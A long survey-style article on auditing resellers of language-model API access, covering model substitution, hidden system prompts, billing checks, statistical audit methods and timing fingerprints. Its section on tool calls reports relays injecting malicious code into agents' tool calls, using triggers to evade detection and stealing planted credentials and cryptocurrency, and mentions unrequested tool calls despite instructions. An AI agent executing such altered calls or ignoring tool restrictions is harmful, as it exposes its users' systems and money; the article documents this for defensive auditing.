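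The official API and the best gateway both reached 97.09% on the same questions, and the worst gateway reached 13.09%, so something at the worst gateway had changed the answers a great deal. The 13.09% cannot be read as the share of requests it sent to GPT-5, because the classifier relies partly on length and format, and a hidden prompt asking for short answers could also lower the figure.

The official comparison matters even more for the memory scores. GPT-4o-mini passed only 8 of 15 checks on OpenAI's own API, so a gateway that scores 8 is doing no worse than the official service. One gateway scored 13, and Lin and colleagues suggest that it may have used another model or managed the conversation differently. A customer might be happy with the higher score, but it would be a problem for a researcher who wanted to study GPT-4o-mini.

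Eight of the ten gateways charged exactly what their published prices implied for GPT-4o, and a ninth charged 7.6% too much. However, the check assumes the reported token counts are accurate. It also does not penalise gateways for withholding OpenAI's discount on recently processed input, which made up almost half the input in these conversations. Seven gateways did not apply the discount, but the check still counted most of their bills as correct.

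### Twenty relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official APIs, and the other ten charged about the same or more.

The team built on KBF's idea of asking questions near the limit of what a model knows, but scored the answers for correctness. They tested 96 candidate questions on the two advertised models and three cheaper ones. For each advertised model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of the cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times, for up to 125 answers per relay and model, and collected a similar set from the official API.

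The researchers flagged a relay if the difference in accuracy was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, or if it was large and nearly significant. For Claude Opus 5, one relay answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API. Another relay's Astra was only 5.6 percentage points less accurate than the official one. Both relays were flagged, so the number of flags doesn't show how bad the service was.

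The test flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten. To judge whether price mattered, suppose it did not, and that the nine flags fell on the 20 relays at random. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine relays out of 20, and in 11,720 of them one price group contains seven or more:

p = 11,720 / 167,960 ≈ 0.07

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Counting only the relays flagged under every scoring rule the team tried gives a split of seven against one, with a p-value of 0.02. Wu and colleagues added that count after the main comparison had missed the threshold, and they warn against treating it as stronger evidence.

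Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but their sample of 24 endpoints at three relays was too small to rule one out. The evidence that cheap relays are worse is therefore only suggestive. A normal price is not much reassurance either, since one of the flagged relays in Wu and colleagues' study charged the official price and had a gap of about 20 points for Opus in both rounds.

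The second round took place 11 to 18 days after the first and covered 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine combinations were flagged in both rounds and 19 in neither. Seven changed status, with five losing their flag and two gaining one. The number of changes falls to six if the same statistical correction is used in both rounds.

Three of the five lost flags were based on gaps of less than nine points, so ordinary variation may explain why they disappeared. But one relay's Astra went from 24 points below the official API to 3 points below, and another's went from slightly above it to 25 points below. Some of the second relay's new answers said that the 2026 Super Bowl had not yet been played, while others to the same question were correct. This looks like partial substitution by an older model, though Wu and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with it. They did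 not test the official API against itself to see how often flags change when the service stays the same.

### Extra tokens and unwanted tool calls

For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. On one question for Astra, the official API counted 36 tokens and two relays counted 4,416. A surplus that large and regular would be consistent with a hidden system prompt, but a relay could also report a false number.

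Six relays let customers check their balance through the API, and all six charged exactly what their reported tokens implied. Only one of them was among the five with a large surplus. It charged the team $1.20, including the extra tokens. This relay would have passed GateScope's billing test, because the charge matched the reported usage.

The extra tokens may also explain some of the accuracy results. Six relays were flagged in both rounds, including all five with a large token surplus. If the extra tokens were real instructions, they could have lowered the accuracy of the genuine model. One relay added about 59,500 tokens to a typical Opus request, and its answers referred to the tools of a coding program, so it had probably wrapped each question in that program's instructions. This obvious alternative to substitution exists at most of the relays with lasting problems, which is some of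 the best evidence for not naming a substitute. Extra tokens are not a complete explanation, because one relay had a surplus of 4,216 tokens for Astra in the second round and normal accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also looked for unwanted tool calls. A tool call is a model's structured request for the customer's software to do something, such as run a command or search the web. They told the models not to use any tools, but four relays returned 30 calls in the first round, 24 of them from a single relay. The official APIs returned none, and no relay returned any in the second round. The team's software did not carry out the calls, and their contents did not show whether the model or the relay had ignored the instruction not to use tools.

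A relay can do more harm by altering a genuine tool call, because the customer's software may carry it out automatically. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 428 relays, which it calls routers, for this. The researchers bought access to 28 from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted stores, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones put malicious code into tool calls. Two used triggers that made such behaviour harder to detect. Seventeen touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned.

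These altered calls are the closest counterpart to injected DNS answers. In both cases, the request may reach the genuine service, but the customer receives something the service did not send. Unlike a DNS injector, the relay handles the reply itself and doesn't have to race the real server. The model provider's log would look normal, and a fingerprint test on ordinary questions could pass.

Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 relay responses to coding and setup requests and confirmed no malicious additions. This result is consistent with *Your Agent Is Mine*. If 9 in 428 relays make such additions, a random sample of 20 relays would include none of them about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also used short, separate requests without passwords or working tools, which gave a malicious relay little to exploit.

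### Whether buyers need a verdict

Someone who has paid for Claude Opus 5 may find "behavioral inconsistency" a frustrating answer, and supporters of outside testing want to offer more. Zhang, Zhang and Qin complain that most methods give only a yes-or-no answer about substitution, and they designed the IRIS gateway audit to identify the substitute and estimate its share of requests. Miao and colleagues do the same after their test has flagged a relay.

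They first record how often the advertised model and each possible substitute choose each answer to their questions. For every substitute *s* and every share of requests *π*, they then calculate how well the mixture would explain the relay's answers:

L(s, π) = Σ n(z) × log[(1 − π) × p₀(z) + π × p_s(z)]

Here n(z) is the number of times the relay gave answer *z*, and p₀(z) and p_s(z) are the probabilities that the advertised model and the substitute give that answer. The sum covers all answers to all questions. The substitute and share with the highest total are the auditor's best estimate.

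Suppose the advertised model picks "blue" 80% of the time and the relay picks it 55% of the time. A substitute that picks blue 30% of the time must be handling half the requests, while one that picks it 10% of the time must be handling about 36%. Further questions can separate these two explanations, because the wrong one will fit some of the answers badly. But a hidden prompt could also have moved the genuine model from 80% to 55%. The calculation doesn't include that possibility, so it picks the best-fitting substitute on its list even if none fits well.

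Miao and colleagues report accurate results in simulations where the true substitute was always on the list of candidates and the settings were normal. On the open market, a relay may use an unlisted model or unusual settings. The naming of GLM-4-9B as the model behind a relay's GPT-5 shows how wrong such an identification can be.

Most buyers don't need to know which model a relay is running. If the relay's "Opus" gets 41% of questions right and the official one gets them all, the buyer has enough reason to leave. A buyer who wants a refund is also better off with a record of identical questions sent to both services, with the answers and charges, than with a theory about the hidden model, which the relay can deny and the buyer can't prove. When judging their own test, Fang and colleagues put avoiding false alarms ahead of catching every substitution, because an accusation can harm an honest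 business.

The cause does matter to some people. Anthropic would need to know whether a relay was selling another model as Claude or real Claude with bad settings before deciding how to respond. An honest relay would need to know what to fix. A researcher who had published results obtained through a relay would like to know which model produced them, but an audit months later can't determine that. The practical remedy is to repeat the work on the official endpoint.

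A more serious problem for buyers is that the published studies often hide the relay's name as well. Lin and colleagues disguise the names of all ten relays, and Wu and colleagues refer to their 20 by number. A buyer can learn that seven of ten cheap relays were flagged, but not whether theirs was one of them. Some websites rank relays by name, but Wu and colleagues found too little about validation and false alarms in the public descriptions of these rankings to treat the scores as proof of a model's identity.

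Buyers then have to run the comparison themselves, which requires an account with the official API. Many people use relays because they can't get one. Buyers without an account can still compare their balance with the reported usage and set their software to reject tool calls they have not allowed.

### Why the studies' rates cannot be combined

| Study | How the team chose relays | What it counted | Result |
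|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three of 17 relays found in research code | Endpoints that failed LLMmap's identity check | 11 of 24 |
| Fang and colleagues | Six platforms in the detailed results | Endpoints flagged by KBF | 7 of 28 |
| Lin and colleagues | Ten commercial gateways | GPT-5 answers recognised as GPT-5 | 13.09% to 97.09% |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays from chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches | Relays flagged for at least one model | 9 of 20 |
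| Liu, Shou and colleagues | 28 paid routers from online stores and 400 free ones from public communities | Routers that put malicious code into tool calls | 9 of 428 |

Two of these rates are close only by coincidence, so neither confirms the other. The rate from the study by Zhang and colleagues is 11 of 24 endpoints (46%), while the rate from the study by Wu and colleagues is 9 of 20 relays (45%). All three relays in the first study had at least one endpoint that failed, so counting relays would have given 100%. Counting combinations of relay and model in the second study would have given 14 of 36, or 39%.

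The teams also sampled different parts of the market. Zhang and colleagues left out services that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter. Wu and colleagues required an English interface, payment by card or PayPal and a deposit of no more than $15, which excluded many of the relays that serve Chinese customers. They also enlarged their sample after a pilot with low-price relays. *Your Agent Is Mine* found some of its paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu. Its 400 free routers would outweigh every other sample in a combined figure.

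Even on the same relays, the tests would not give the same rate. Model Equality Testing reacts to a changed temperature, KBF is mostly insensitive to it, and a search for altered tool calls measures something different from both. The models tested also differ, from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, as do the dates. Wu and colleagues reject pooling for similar reasons.

None of the five teams drew a random sample or weighted relays by their number of customers. A relay with millions of requests a day counts the same as one with a handful, so the share of relay customers who receive something other than what they paid for is still unknown.

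## Whether anything can replace the known correct answer that DNS studies have

To say that a relay has swapped a model, or even that its answers fall short, an auditor has to know what an honest service would have returned. This is easy for the DNS root. The server IDs are published, and there is only one correct set of records because, as Nosyk and colleagues note, each operator has a contract to serve an identical copy of the same file. A language model has no single correct answer, and disagreement about outside probing stems mainly from this difference. But the root is an unusually easy part of DNS to check, so the contrast with DNS as a whole is less sharp than it looks.

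### DNS names with many correct answers

Large websites use content delivery networks, companies that keep copies of a site on servers around the world and direct each visitor to a nearby one. People who look up the same name in Lagos and Lima may therefore receive different addresses, both correct. In *Tracking the Stray Sheep*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent queries for 2,283 popular names to about 10,000 resolvers. Some names produced up to 10,000 different paths, each a chain of aliases ending in an address.

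Pearce, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Global Measurement of DNS Manipulation*, built a system called Iris to find censorship despite this variety. They queried 6,020 resolvers in 151 countries for about 2,300 names, many of them politically or morally sensitive. They sent the same queries to four control resolvers that they expected to return unmanipulated answers: two run by Google, one in Germany and one of their own in Berkeley.

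Iris checks for consistency by comparing each answer with those from the controls. The answers can match in address, network operator, web page, security certificate or content delivery network. Iris also verifies answers independently of the controls, by connecting to the address and checking whether the server there has a valid certificate for the requested site. An impostor normally can't get one, because certificates go only to whoever controls the domain name.

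An answer counts as correct if it passes any one of these checks. No single check was enough, since the same-network check accepted about 90% of answers, the same-address check about 80% and the certificate check 55%. Of 13.6 million answers, 41,778 (0.31%) failed every check and were flagged as manipulated. The weakness of this lenient rule is that an impostor has to pass only the easiest check. Pearce and colleagues concede that a censor could escape detection by returning a wrong address in the same network as the right one.

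Later work found that the consistency checks are much less reliable than the certificates. *CERTainty* (Tsai, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined six months of data from Censored Planet, a monitoring platform that uses Iris's consistency checks without its independent verification. Of the cases that those checks flagged, 72.45% were false alarms. The checks also missed 9.7% of the manipulation that the study found from certificates and from pages announcing that a site was blocked. These figures assume that the study's own method is correct, but it had been tested against the block pages, which are strong evidence of manipulation.

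Wu, Wang and colleagues found an even worse case in www.baidu.com, which has servers in the networks of several Chinese providers. They sorted the answers by hand and found that 0.8% of resolvers returned manipulated ones. A consistency check flagged 37.7% of the results, so about 98% of its flags were wrong. The team used only the same-network check from Iris, because 15% of the names in their study had neither a certificate nor a web page to examine. The full Iris rule would have accepted any address that presented Baidu's certificate.

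Their own method flagged 1.15% of the Baidu results, including all the manipulated ones. It links paths that share an owner or network and flags those with few links to the paths that most resolvers report. The majority result in effect replaces the known correct answer. This is reasonable in DNS, where about 4.5% of the team's queries encountered manipulation, but it would be risky among relays, where Wu, Zhao and colleagues flagged nine of the 20 they tested.

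When a domain has no single correct DNS answer, researchers can still check the certificate, which does not depend on what other servers return. Until providers sign their models' answers, auditors of relays can use only consistency checks, which caused most of the false alarms in Iris.

### What an auditor can compare a model with

For an openly published model, the best reference is a local copy of the weights. It doesn't change, it can produce as many answers as the auditor wants, and it gives the probability of every token. The auditor has to assume that the service advertises exactly those weights and that an honest host would run them roughly as the auditor does.

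The second assumption can fail even when the model's developer hosts it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *API-TAIL* that the developer's own endpoint for one model they studied applied a presence penalty of about 1.5. This setting lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, which makes the text less repetitive. An auditor who ran the published weights without the penalty would have found a real difference between the model and the developer's own service.

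For Claude, GPT and other closed models, the official endpoint is the only direct source of genuine answers. An auditor who uses it as the reference has to trust the company to send every request to the advertised model and apply the requested settings. If the official endpoint rerouted some requests to a smaller model, the reference would contain answers from both models, and a relay that made the same swap could pass. If the company updated the model after the auditor collected the reference, an honest relay that forwarded requests to the new version could fail.

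Fang and colleagues state the assumption about settings and describe KBF as a fingerprint of the endpoint, not of the weights alone. "Official" can also mean several things, since their own references included Claude Opus 4.6 on Amazon's cloud and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Google's, both reached through OpenRouter. KBF may well be insensitive to differences between such hosts, but a more sensitive test could flag an honest relay just for using Anthropic's own API.

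An auditor with neither the weights nor an official account can still compare a service's answers with its earlier ones. Monitoring over time uses this comparison to show that something changed, but it can't show which version was genuine. The earlier answers are a valid reference only if the service started with the genuine model. A relay that has substituted the model since its first day will look consistent, while one that passes on an official update will look as if it has started substituting.

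### Why a larger sample can make false alarms worse

If the auditor has a trustworthy reference that shows the model in only one configuration, collecting more data can do harm, even though it is the usual remedy for an unreliable test.

A test could score each answer and compare the relay's average with a known reference average. If a relay serves the right model but adds a system prompt, the prompt might shift its scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 answers, the uncertainty in the average is also a tenth of a standard deviation, so the shift is hard to distinguish from chance and the relay passes. With 1,000 answers, the uncertainty is about a third as large, so the shift is more than three times the uncertainty and the test wrongly fails the relay.

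Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CertClaim* with coding agents, which use a model to read, edit and run code. They served Qwen3.5-27B honestly in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allows. Some configurations turned off the model's reasoning, the text it generates before answering, and others changed the system prompt or the number format of the weights. They then audited the service with six existing tests.

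Every test flagged some honest configuration. Model Equality Testing, the rank-based uniformity test and the IRIS gateway audit flagged the service in every audit run with reasoning turned off. KBF flagged 67.5% of audits under one of the reasoning presets, although its developers had seen no false alarms when they varied other settings, such as the temperature. A test can therefore tolerate changes to the settings its developers tried and still raise false alarms when a different setting changes.

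The researchers then used their own measurements of how the agent worked, still comparing them only with the default configuration. Across six set-ups with open models, the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0% with four.

Making the test more tolerant did not solve the problem, because honest configuration changes often altered the agent's behaviour more than changes to the model did. To let every honest configuration of Qwen3.5-27B pass, Lu and colleagues had to set the tolerance so wide that the test missed all three altered versions they tried, including a 4-bit copy. Overall, it detected the substitution in only 26.3% of audits of substitutes.

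CertClaim, the method they propose, replaces the single reference with a list of permitted configurations. The auditor runs the genuine model in each of them and calculates a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the service used that configuration. The method rejects the service only if every configuration on the list has a p-value of 5% or less:

reject if max p(g) ≤ 0.05, taken over all permitted configurations *g*

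If the p-values for three configurations are 0.001, 0.03 and 0.20, the service passes because the third configuration could explain its behaviour. An honest service uses one of the listed configurations, and the p-value for that configuration is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. A service fails only if every p-value is 0.05 or lower, so an honest service fails at most 5% of the time, however many answers the auditor collects.

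CertClaim also requires a single configuration to fit all the evidence. If a service's coding style fits only the configuration with reasoning and its factual answers fit only the one without, no honest service could have produced both, so the method rejects the service. With the list, the false-alarm rate for Qwen3.5-27B on the same evidence fell from 68.6% to 1.4%.

The guarantee holds only for configurations on the list, which someone has to choose. Lu and colleagues chose six to nine per model, based on model documentation and common practice. They permitted the official 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B but counted the official 4-bit version as a substitute. A host that thinks its customers should accept either version would call a flag on the 4-bit version a false alarm, and more data couldn't settle that disagreement. A longer list would protect more honest hosts from being flagged, but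 it would also make substitution by a dishonest host harder to detect.

### How API-TAIL allows for honest differences

API-TAIL, which Mei and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the same idea to partial substitution. It relies on the fact that a host's settings affect all of its answers, while partial substitution adds a few answers from a different source. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights but needs only the text of the answers from the service.

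The first step measures how surprising each answer is. The auditor feeds the prompt and the answer through a local copy of the advertised model, which gives the probability *q* of each token that the service returned. The surprisal of a token is

s = −log q

A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.61. The raw total would be unfair to an answer on a subject where many wordings are plausible, so the program also calculates the average surprisal *H* that the model's own choices would have at each position, and their variance σ². The score of the whole answer is

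z = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²)

where both sums run over the tokens in the answer. Suppose an answer has an expected total surprisal of 80 and a standard deviation of 8. If its actual total is 92, its score is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the total is 108, the score is 3.5, and the advertised model would rarely have written such an answer.

The second step adjusts for the host's temperature setting. If the service runs at a higher temperature than the auditor assumes, nearly all its answers will look too surprising. The program therefore recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. Because the same temperature is applied to the whole batch, this adjustment can cancel a general shift in the scores but not a handful of strange answers among many normal ones.

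The third step counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, a batch of 200 from an honest service would contain about 0.3 such answers on average. But repetition penalties and system prompts do not affect scores exactly as a temperature change does, so some honest services produce more.

The last step sets the threshold to allow for them. The auditor runs the genuine model locally in 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, number formats and other settings. For each configuration, the program simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the number of outliers that 95% of those audits do not exceed. The highest of these numbers becomes the threshold. If the number is 3 for most configurations but 7 for one with a repetition penalty, the audit flags a service only when it finds at least 8 outliers. The actual thresholds ranged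 from 5 to 8 outliers in 200 answers.

Fitting the temperature keeps this threshold low. Without this step, the threshold had to cover every temperature an honest host might use, and the test lost all its power to detect the main substitute in three of four set-ups.

### Results at 26 honest endpoints

Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL on real services reached through OpenRouter. They classed 26 endpoints as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-it. They requested short answers at a fixed temperature and longer answers with each host's default settings. For each endpoint and request type, they simulated 4,000 audits by drawing 200 answers at a time from a larger collection.

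To measure power, they mixed real answers from cheaper models with local answers from the advertised model, for 16 combinations of advertised model, type of request and substitute. The table shows the results when the substitute handled 10% of 200 requests.

| Advertised model and type of request | Honest endpoints | Highest false-alarm rate | Power, from hardest to easiest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
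| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | 17 | 3.5% | 33% to 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | 17 | 0.2% | 0% to 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short answers | 9 | 0.3% | 89% to 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long answers | 9 | 6.9% | 100% |

No honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%, and power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. These are good results for a test that uses only text, and much better than early attempts to detect partial substitution would suggest.

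All three failures involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. When it came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test had no power to detect it. Raising the substitute's share to 25% and the number of requests to 400 increased the power only to 7%. When another company hosted the same release, the test detected it 69% of the time at a 10% share with 200 requests. The model was nominally the same, so the difference probably comes from how the two companies ran it. Power measured with one host's copy of a substitute may not apply to another's.

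The false-alarm rates also depend on which endpoints the team counted as honest. The team couldn't confirm from server logs which model had answered, so they relied on the hosts' documentation and a short check that each endpoint applied the requested temperature. They set aside ten endpoints that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or didn't apply the requested temperature. One of these openly adds a system prompt to Qwen, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. With long answers, API-TAIL also flagged four of the five 4-bit Gemma endpoints in more than 10% of audits.

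The 6.9% limit therefore applies only to hosts that behave much like the configurations on the list. An honest relay that adds thousands of tokens of instructions to every request would probably fail.

Removing the five configurations that include penalties from the list raised the false-alarm rate for the developer's own Qwen endpoint from at most 3.5% to 26.9%. An auditor who had not thought to include penalties would often have wrongly concluded that the developer was not serving its own model.

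The researchers also adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test to use the same list of honest configurations. With 200 requests and short answers, neither test ever detected the main substitute when it handled 10% of requests, for either advertised model. The adapted Model Equality Testing used only two answers per prompt, but a separate trial on Qwen with the usual ten also detected nothing, even when the substitute handled a quarter of the requests. Because the researchers were adapting tests that compete with their own, these results may understate how well the older tests can perform. Still, these tests respond to any difference in the overall distribution of answers, so a threshold high enough to allow every honest difference will also allow a small amount of substitution.

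### How many requests it takes to catch occasional substitution

Part of the difficulty has nothing to do with the reference. If a relay swaps a share *s* of its requests at random, the chance that a sample of *n* requests contains no substituted answer is

(1 − s)^n

If 10% of answers are substituted, an auditor who sends 20 requests still has a 12% chance of receiving no substituted answers. The auditor needs 29 requests to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one, 59 if the share is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%.

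A single outlier is rarely enough to show substitution, because honest services produce outliers too. In the set-up with short answers from Qwen, API-TAIL needs at least 8 outliers among 200 answers to flag a relay. If the relay sends 10% of requests to a substitute, about 20 of the answers come from the substitute. Ignoring any outliers from the genuine model, the audit flags the relay just over 90% of the time if 60% of the substitute's answers count as outliers (12 on average), a little more than half the time if 40% do (8 on average), and only about 5% of the time if 20% do (4 on average).

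This is why the same number of requests can detect one substitute every time and usually miss another. In this set-up, API-TAIL always detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at a 10% share, but detected the previous Qwen release from the outside host only 33% of the time, rising to 62% with 400 requests. More requests help when the substitute produces outliers more often than honest services do, but add almost nothing otherwise, as with long answers from the developer's copy of that release.

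The formula will greatly overstate the chance of detection if the relay doesn't choose requests at random, for instance if it substitutes only in long conversations and the auditor sends short questions.

### Answers that depend on the conversation so far

Auditing long conversations can also cause false alarms. In November 2026, Tian reported in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model that continues another model's conversation picks up some of that model's style. This can happen at an honest relay whenever a customer switches models partway through a conversation.

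In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took over conversations that smaller open models had begun. A text classifier's odds that the earlier model had written Sonnet's replies rose by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-6.1 Sol. An auditor who ran a classifier over such a conversation could mistake the genuine Sonnet for the model that came before it.

A model's own earlier answers can have a similar effect. Tian asked nine models for random choices, such as a digit or a coin flip, both in fresh conversations and several turns into long ones. A threshold set using the fresh conversations, and meant to flag about 5% of honest sessions, flagged 28% of honest long conversations for Claude Sonnet, 34% for Claude Haiku and 100% for Gemma-3-27B. Gemma's "random" digit was 3 in 94% of cases in fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of cases in long ones.

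Model Equality Testing did worse. When its reference came from fresh conversations, it rejected each of the nine genuine models in 55% to 100% of trials. KBF did better when Tian tried a reduced version on two models. Its own calibration rule kept the false-alarm rate at 3%, perhaps because a stored fact depends less on the preceding conversation than a supposedly random choice does.

The obvious remedy is to give the reference the same conversation history. In Tian's method, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official endpoint four times, then ranks the relay's reply among the four official ones by how much each looks like the advertised model. An honest relay's reply comes from the same source as the official ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the five places. Combining the ranks from four turns gave a false-alarm rate of 5.6% over 160 honest sessions with Sonnet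 and Sol, close to the intended 5%.

The official replies have to use the same settings as the relay's and should be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, three or more rejections would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the official model had changed. Collecting both sets of replies at the same time avoids this uncertainty. Auditing four turns then takes 16 extra requests to the official API, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

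## Whether response times can expose a substitute or a relay

The tests described so far compare what a service writes. A customer can also measure how fast it responds to ordinary requests, at no extra cost. Smaller models are cheaper largely because they do less computation per token, so a cheap substitute should usually answer faster than the model it replaces. A relay should add a delay because it lengthens the route. These two effects can offset each other, and other causes of delay can be larger than either.

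### Where the time goes

A request travels to the model's host directly or through a relay, which processes it before forwarding it. At the host, the request may wait in a queue for a free processor. The model then reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and produces the first token. It generates the remaining tokens one at a time.

According to Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, the time to first token mostly reflects queueing and prompt reading, while the inter-token time mostly reflects generation. With the network and a relay included, the sums are

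time to first token = network travel + relay processing + queueing + prompt reading

time to full answer = time to first token + Σ inter-token times

A constant delay does not change the inter-token times. If every piece of an answer arrives 140 ms late, the gaps between the pieces stay the same. Only variation in the delay, known as jitter, changes those gaps.

Suppose a customer compares an official endpoint with two relays, one honest and one that uses a smaller model. Each relay adds 80 ms. The smaller model processes the prompt in 150 ms instead of 400 ms and generates each token in 8 ms instead of 20 ms.

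| | Official endpoint | Honest relay | Relay with a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network travel | 60 ms | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Relay processing | none | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Queueing | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Prompt reading | 400 ms | 400 ms | 150 ms |
| Time to first token | 560 ms | 640 ms | 390 ms |
| Inter-token time | 20 ms | 20 ms | 8 ms |
| Full answer of 301 tokens | 6.56 s | 6.64 s | 2.79 s |

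A customer who looked for a relay by its extra delay would miss the dishonest one, which starts answering 170 ms sooner than the official endpoint. If load on that relay's host increased the queue from 100 to 350 ms, its time to first token would be 640 ms, the same as the honest relay's. The inter-token time would still distinguish the two models, but it couldn't show that either service was a relay, because the 80 ms delays every token equally and so doesn't change the time between them.

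Response times are even harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. If the service hides the reasoning, a thousand hidden tokens at 20 ms each delay the first visible token by 20 seconds, and the number of hidden tokens can vary greatly between requests. Finding an 80 ms relay delay in such data would take a very large number of requests.

### Identifying models by the gaps between tokens

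The best-known attempt to use inter-token times is *LLMs Have Rhythm*, by Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025). They first timed 16 small open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on one consumer graphics card. The average gap between tokens ranged from 2.9 ms for the smallest Llama model to 9.9 ms for the largest Gemma model. Larger models were generally slower, and every model had its own pattern of pauses and fluctuations.

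Much of that pattern depended on the hardware. On the same computer's main processor, the average gaps were 20 to 140 ms, roughly ten times as long. An auditor who had timed a model on one kind of chip could not have recognised it by its speed on the other. Alhazbi and colleagues suggest recalibrating whenever the hardware changes, but a relay's customer doesn't know what the hardware is or when it changes.

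The network also affected the timings. Over a local network, the averages rose by less than a millisecond. When the client was in Sweden and the server in Qatar, the average gap between packets, the units in which a network carries data, was 57 to 176 ms, with standard deviations of 100 to 306 ms. Some software on the way probably bundled many tokens into each packet, because a longer route alone would delay each packet without widening the average gap that much. On this route, the models' distributions overlapped so much that simple statistics could no longer tell them apart.

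The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 36 features of the traffic, such as the packet rate and the regularity of the gaps, each calculated over half a second. The network recognised most of the small models well, even on the Sweden–Qatar route.

They then applied the method to ten proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which they used through the companies' chat websites. They trained the classifier on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model and tested it on new traffic in three situations:

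| Test traffic | Weighted F1 score |
|---|---|
| Collected on a different day | 85% |
| Collected in Sweden after training in Qatar | 74% |
| Sent through a VPN in Germany | 71% |

Random guessing among ten models would score about 10%, so the traffic contains information about the model or its host. But a drop from 85% to 74% after a change of network is a problem for an audit, because a larger sample won't necessarily correct it. If a new route makes one model's traffic look like another's, an auditor could send a thousand requests over that route and still identify the wrong model.

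The experiment also doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from the model. Each company streams text through its own servers and website, and in many of its errors the classifier mistook one model for another from the same company. It may therefore have partly learned how OpenAI or Mistral delivers text. A relay sends that text on through its own software, which could remove such a pattern from a genuine model's answers. The VPN test doesn't show whether this would happen, because a VPN carries the website's traffic without rewriting the stream.

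### How much of a traffic fingerprint is timing

A larger benchmark from September 2026 separates timing from the other information in network traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied what an eavesdropper could learn from encrypted traffic. They ran ten open models on their own server, sent each of 60 prompts to every model 100 times, and recorded all 60,000 exchanges. A classifier that used the times, sizes and directions of the packets identified the model with 97.7% accuracy.

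To find out which features mattered, the researchers repeated the test with one exchange per model and prompt. All 168 features together gave 95.7% accuracy. The 28 timing features alone gave 66.5%, and removing them left the accuracy at 95.7%. Features of bursts, meaning runs of packets in the same direction, gave 94.2% alone. Some of these burst features also measure durations and gaps, so the results don't show that timing is worthless. But the 97.7% can't be taken as the accuracy of timing alone.

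Packet sizes help an eavesdropper because they reflect the lengths of words that encryption hides. A relay's customer can read the words and so learns much less from the sizes. Some of the size differences may not come from the text. The smallest burst in a response had an almost fixed size for each model, with eight different sizes across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues think these sizes could reflect end markers or metadata. If that metadata included the model's name, a longer name alone would change the size, and a relay can insert any name.

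Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint reflects the whole serving system. Their classifier could separate two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it most often confused two models with different architectures. Its accuracy also fell after changes an honest service might make. Adding instructions before and after each prompt, much as a relay's hidden system prompt might, reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%.

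### Estimating a model's size from its reading time

The time a model takes to read a prompt depends fairly predictably on the model's size, so an auditor might be able to estimate that size without a library of known fingerprints. Ellis, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (July 2026). They sent long prompts and requested only one token, so that reading took up most of the response time.

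While reading, a model compares each token with those before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. It does this in every layer, and the work per comparison grows with the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The method therefore assumes

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

Here *T* is the response time, *L* the number of layers, *ℓ* the prompt length in tokens and *d* the width. The researchers timed models of known size to find β, which depends on the hardware and software, and α, which covers fixed delays. They could then solve the equation for *L* in an unknown model.

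With typical values from Llama 3 for the other dimensions, the number of parameters is approximately

P ≈ 2 × V × d + 13 × L × d²

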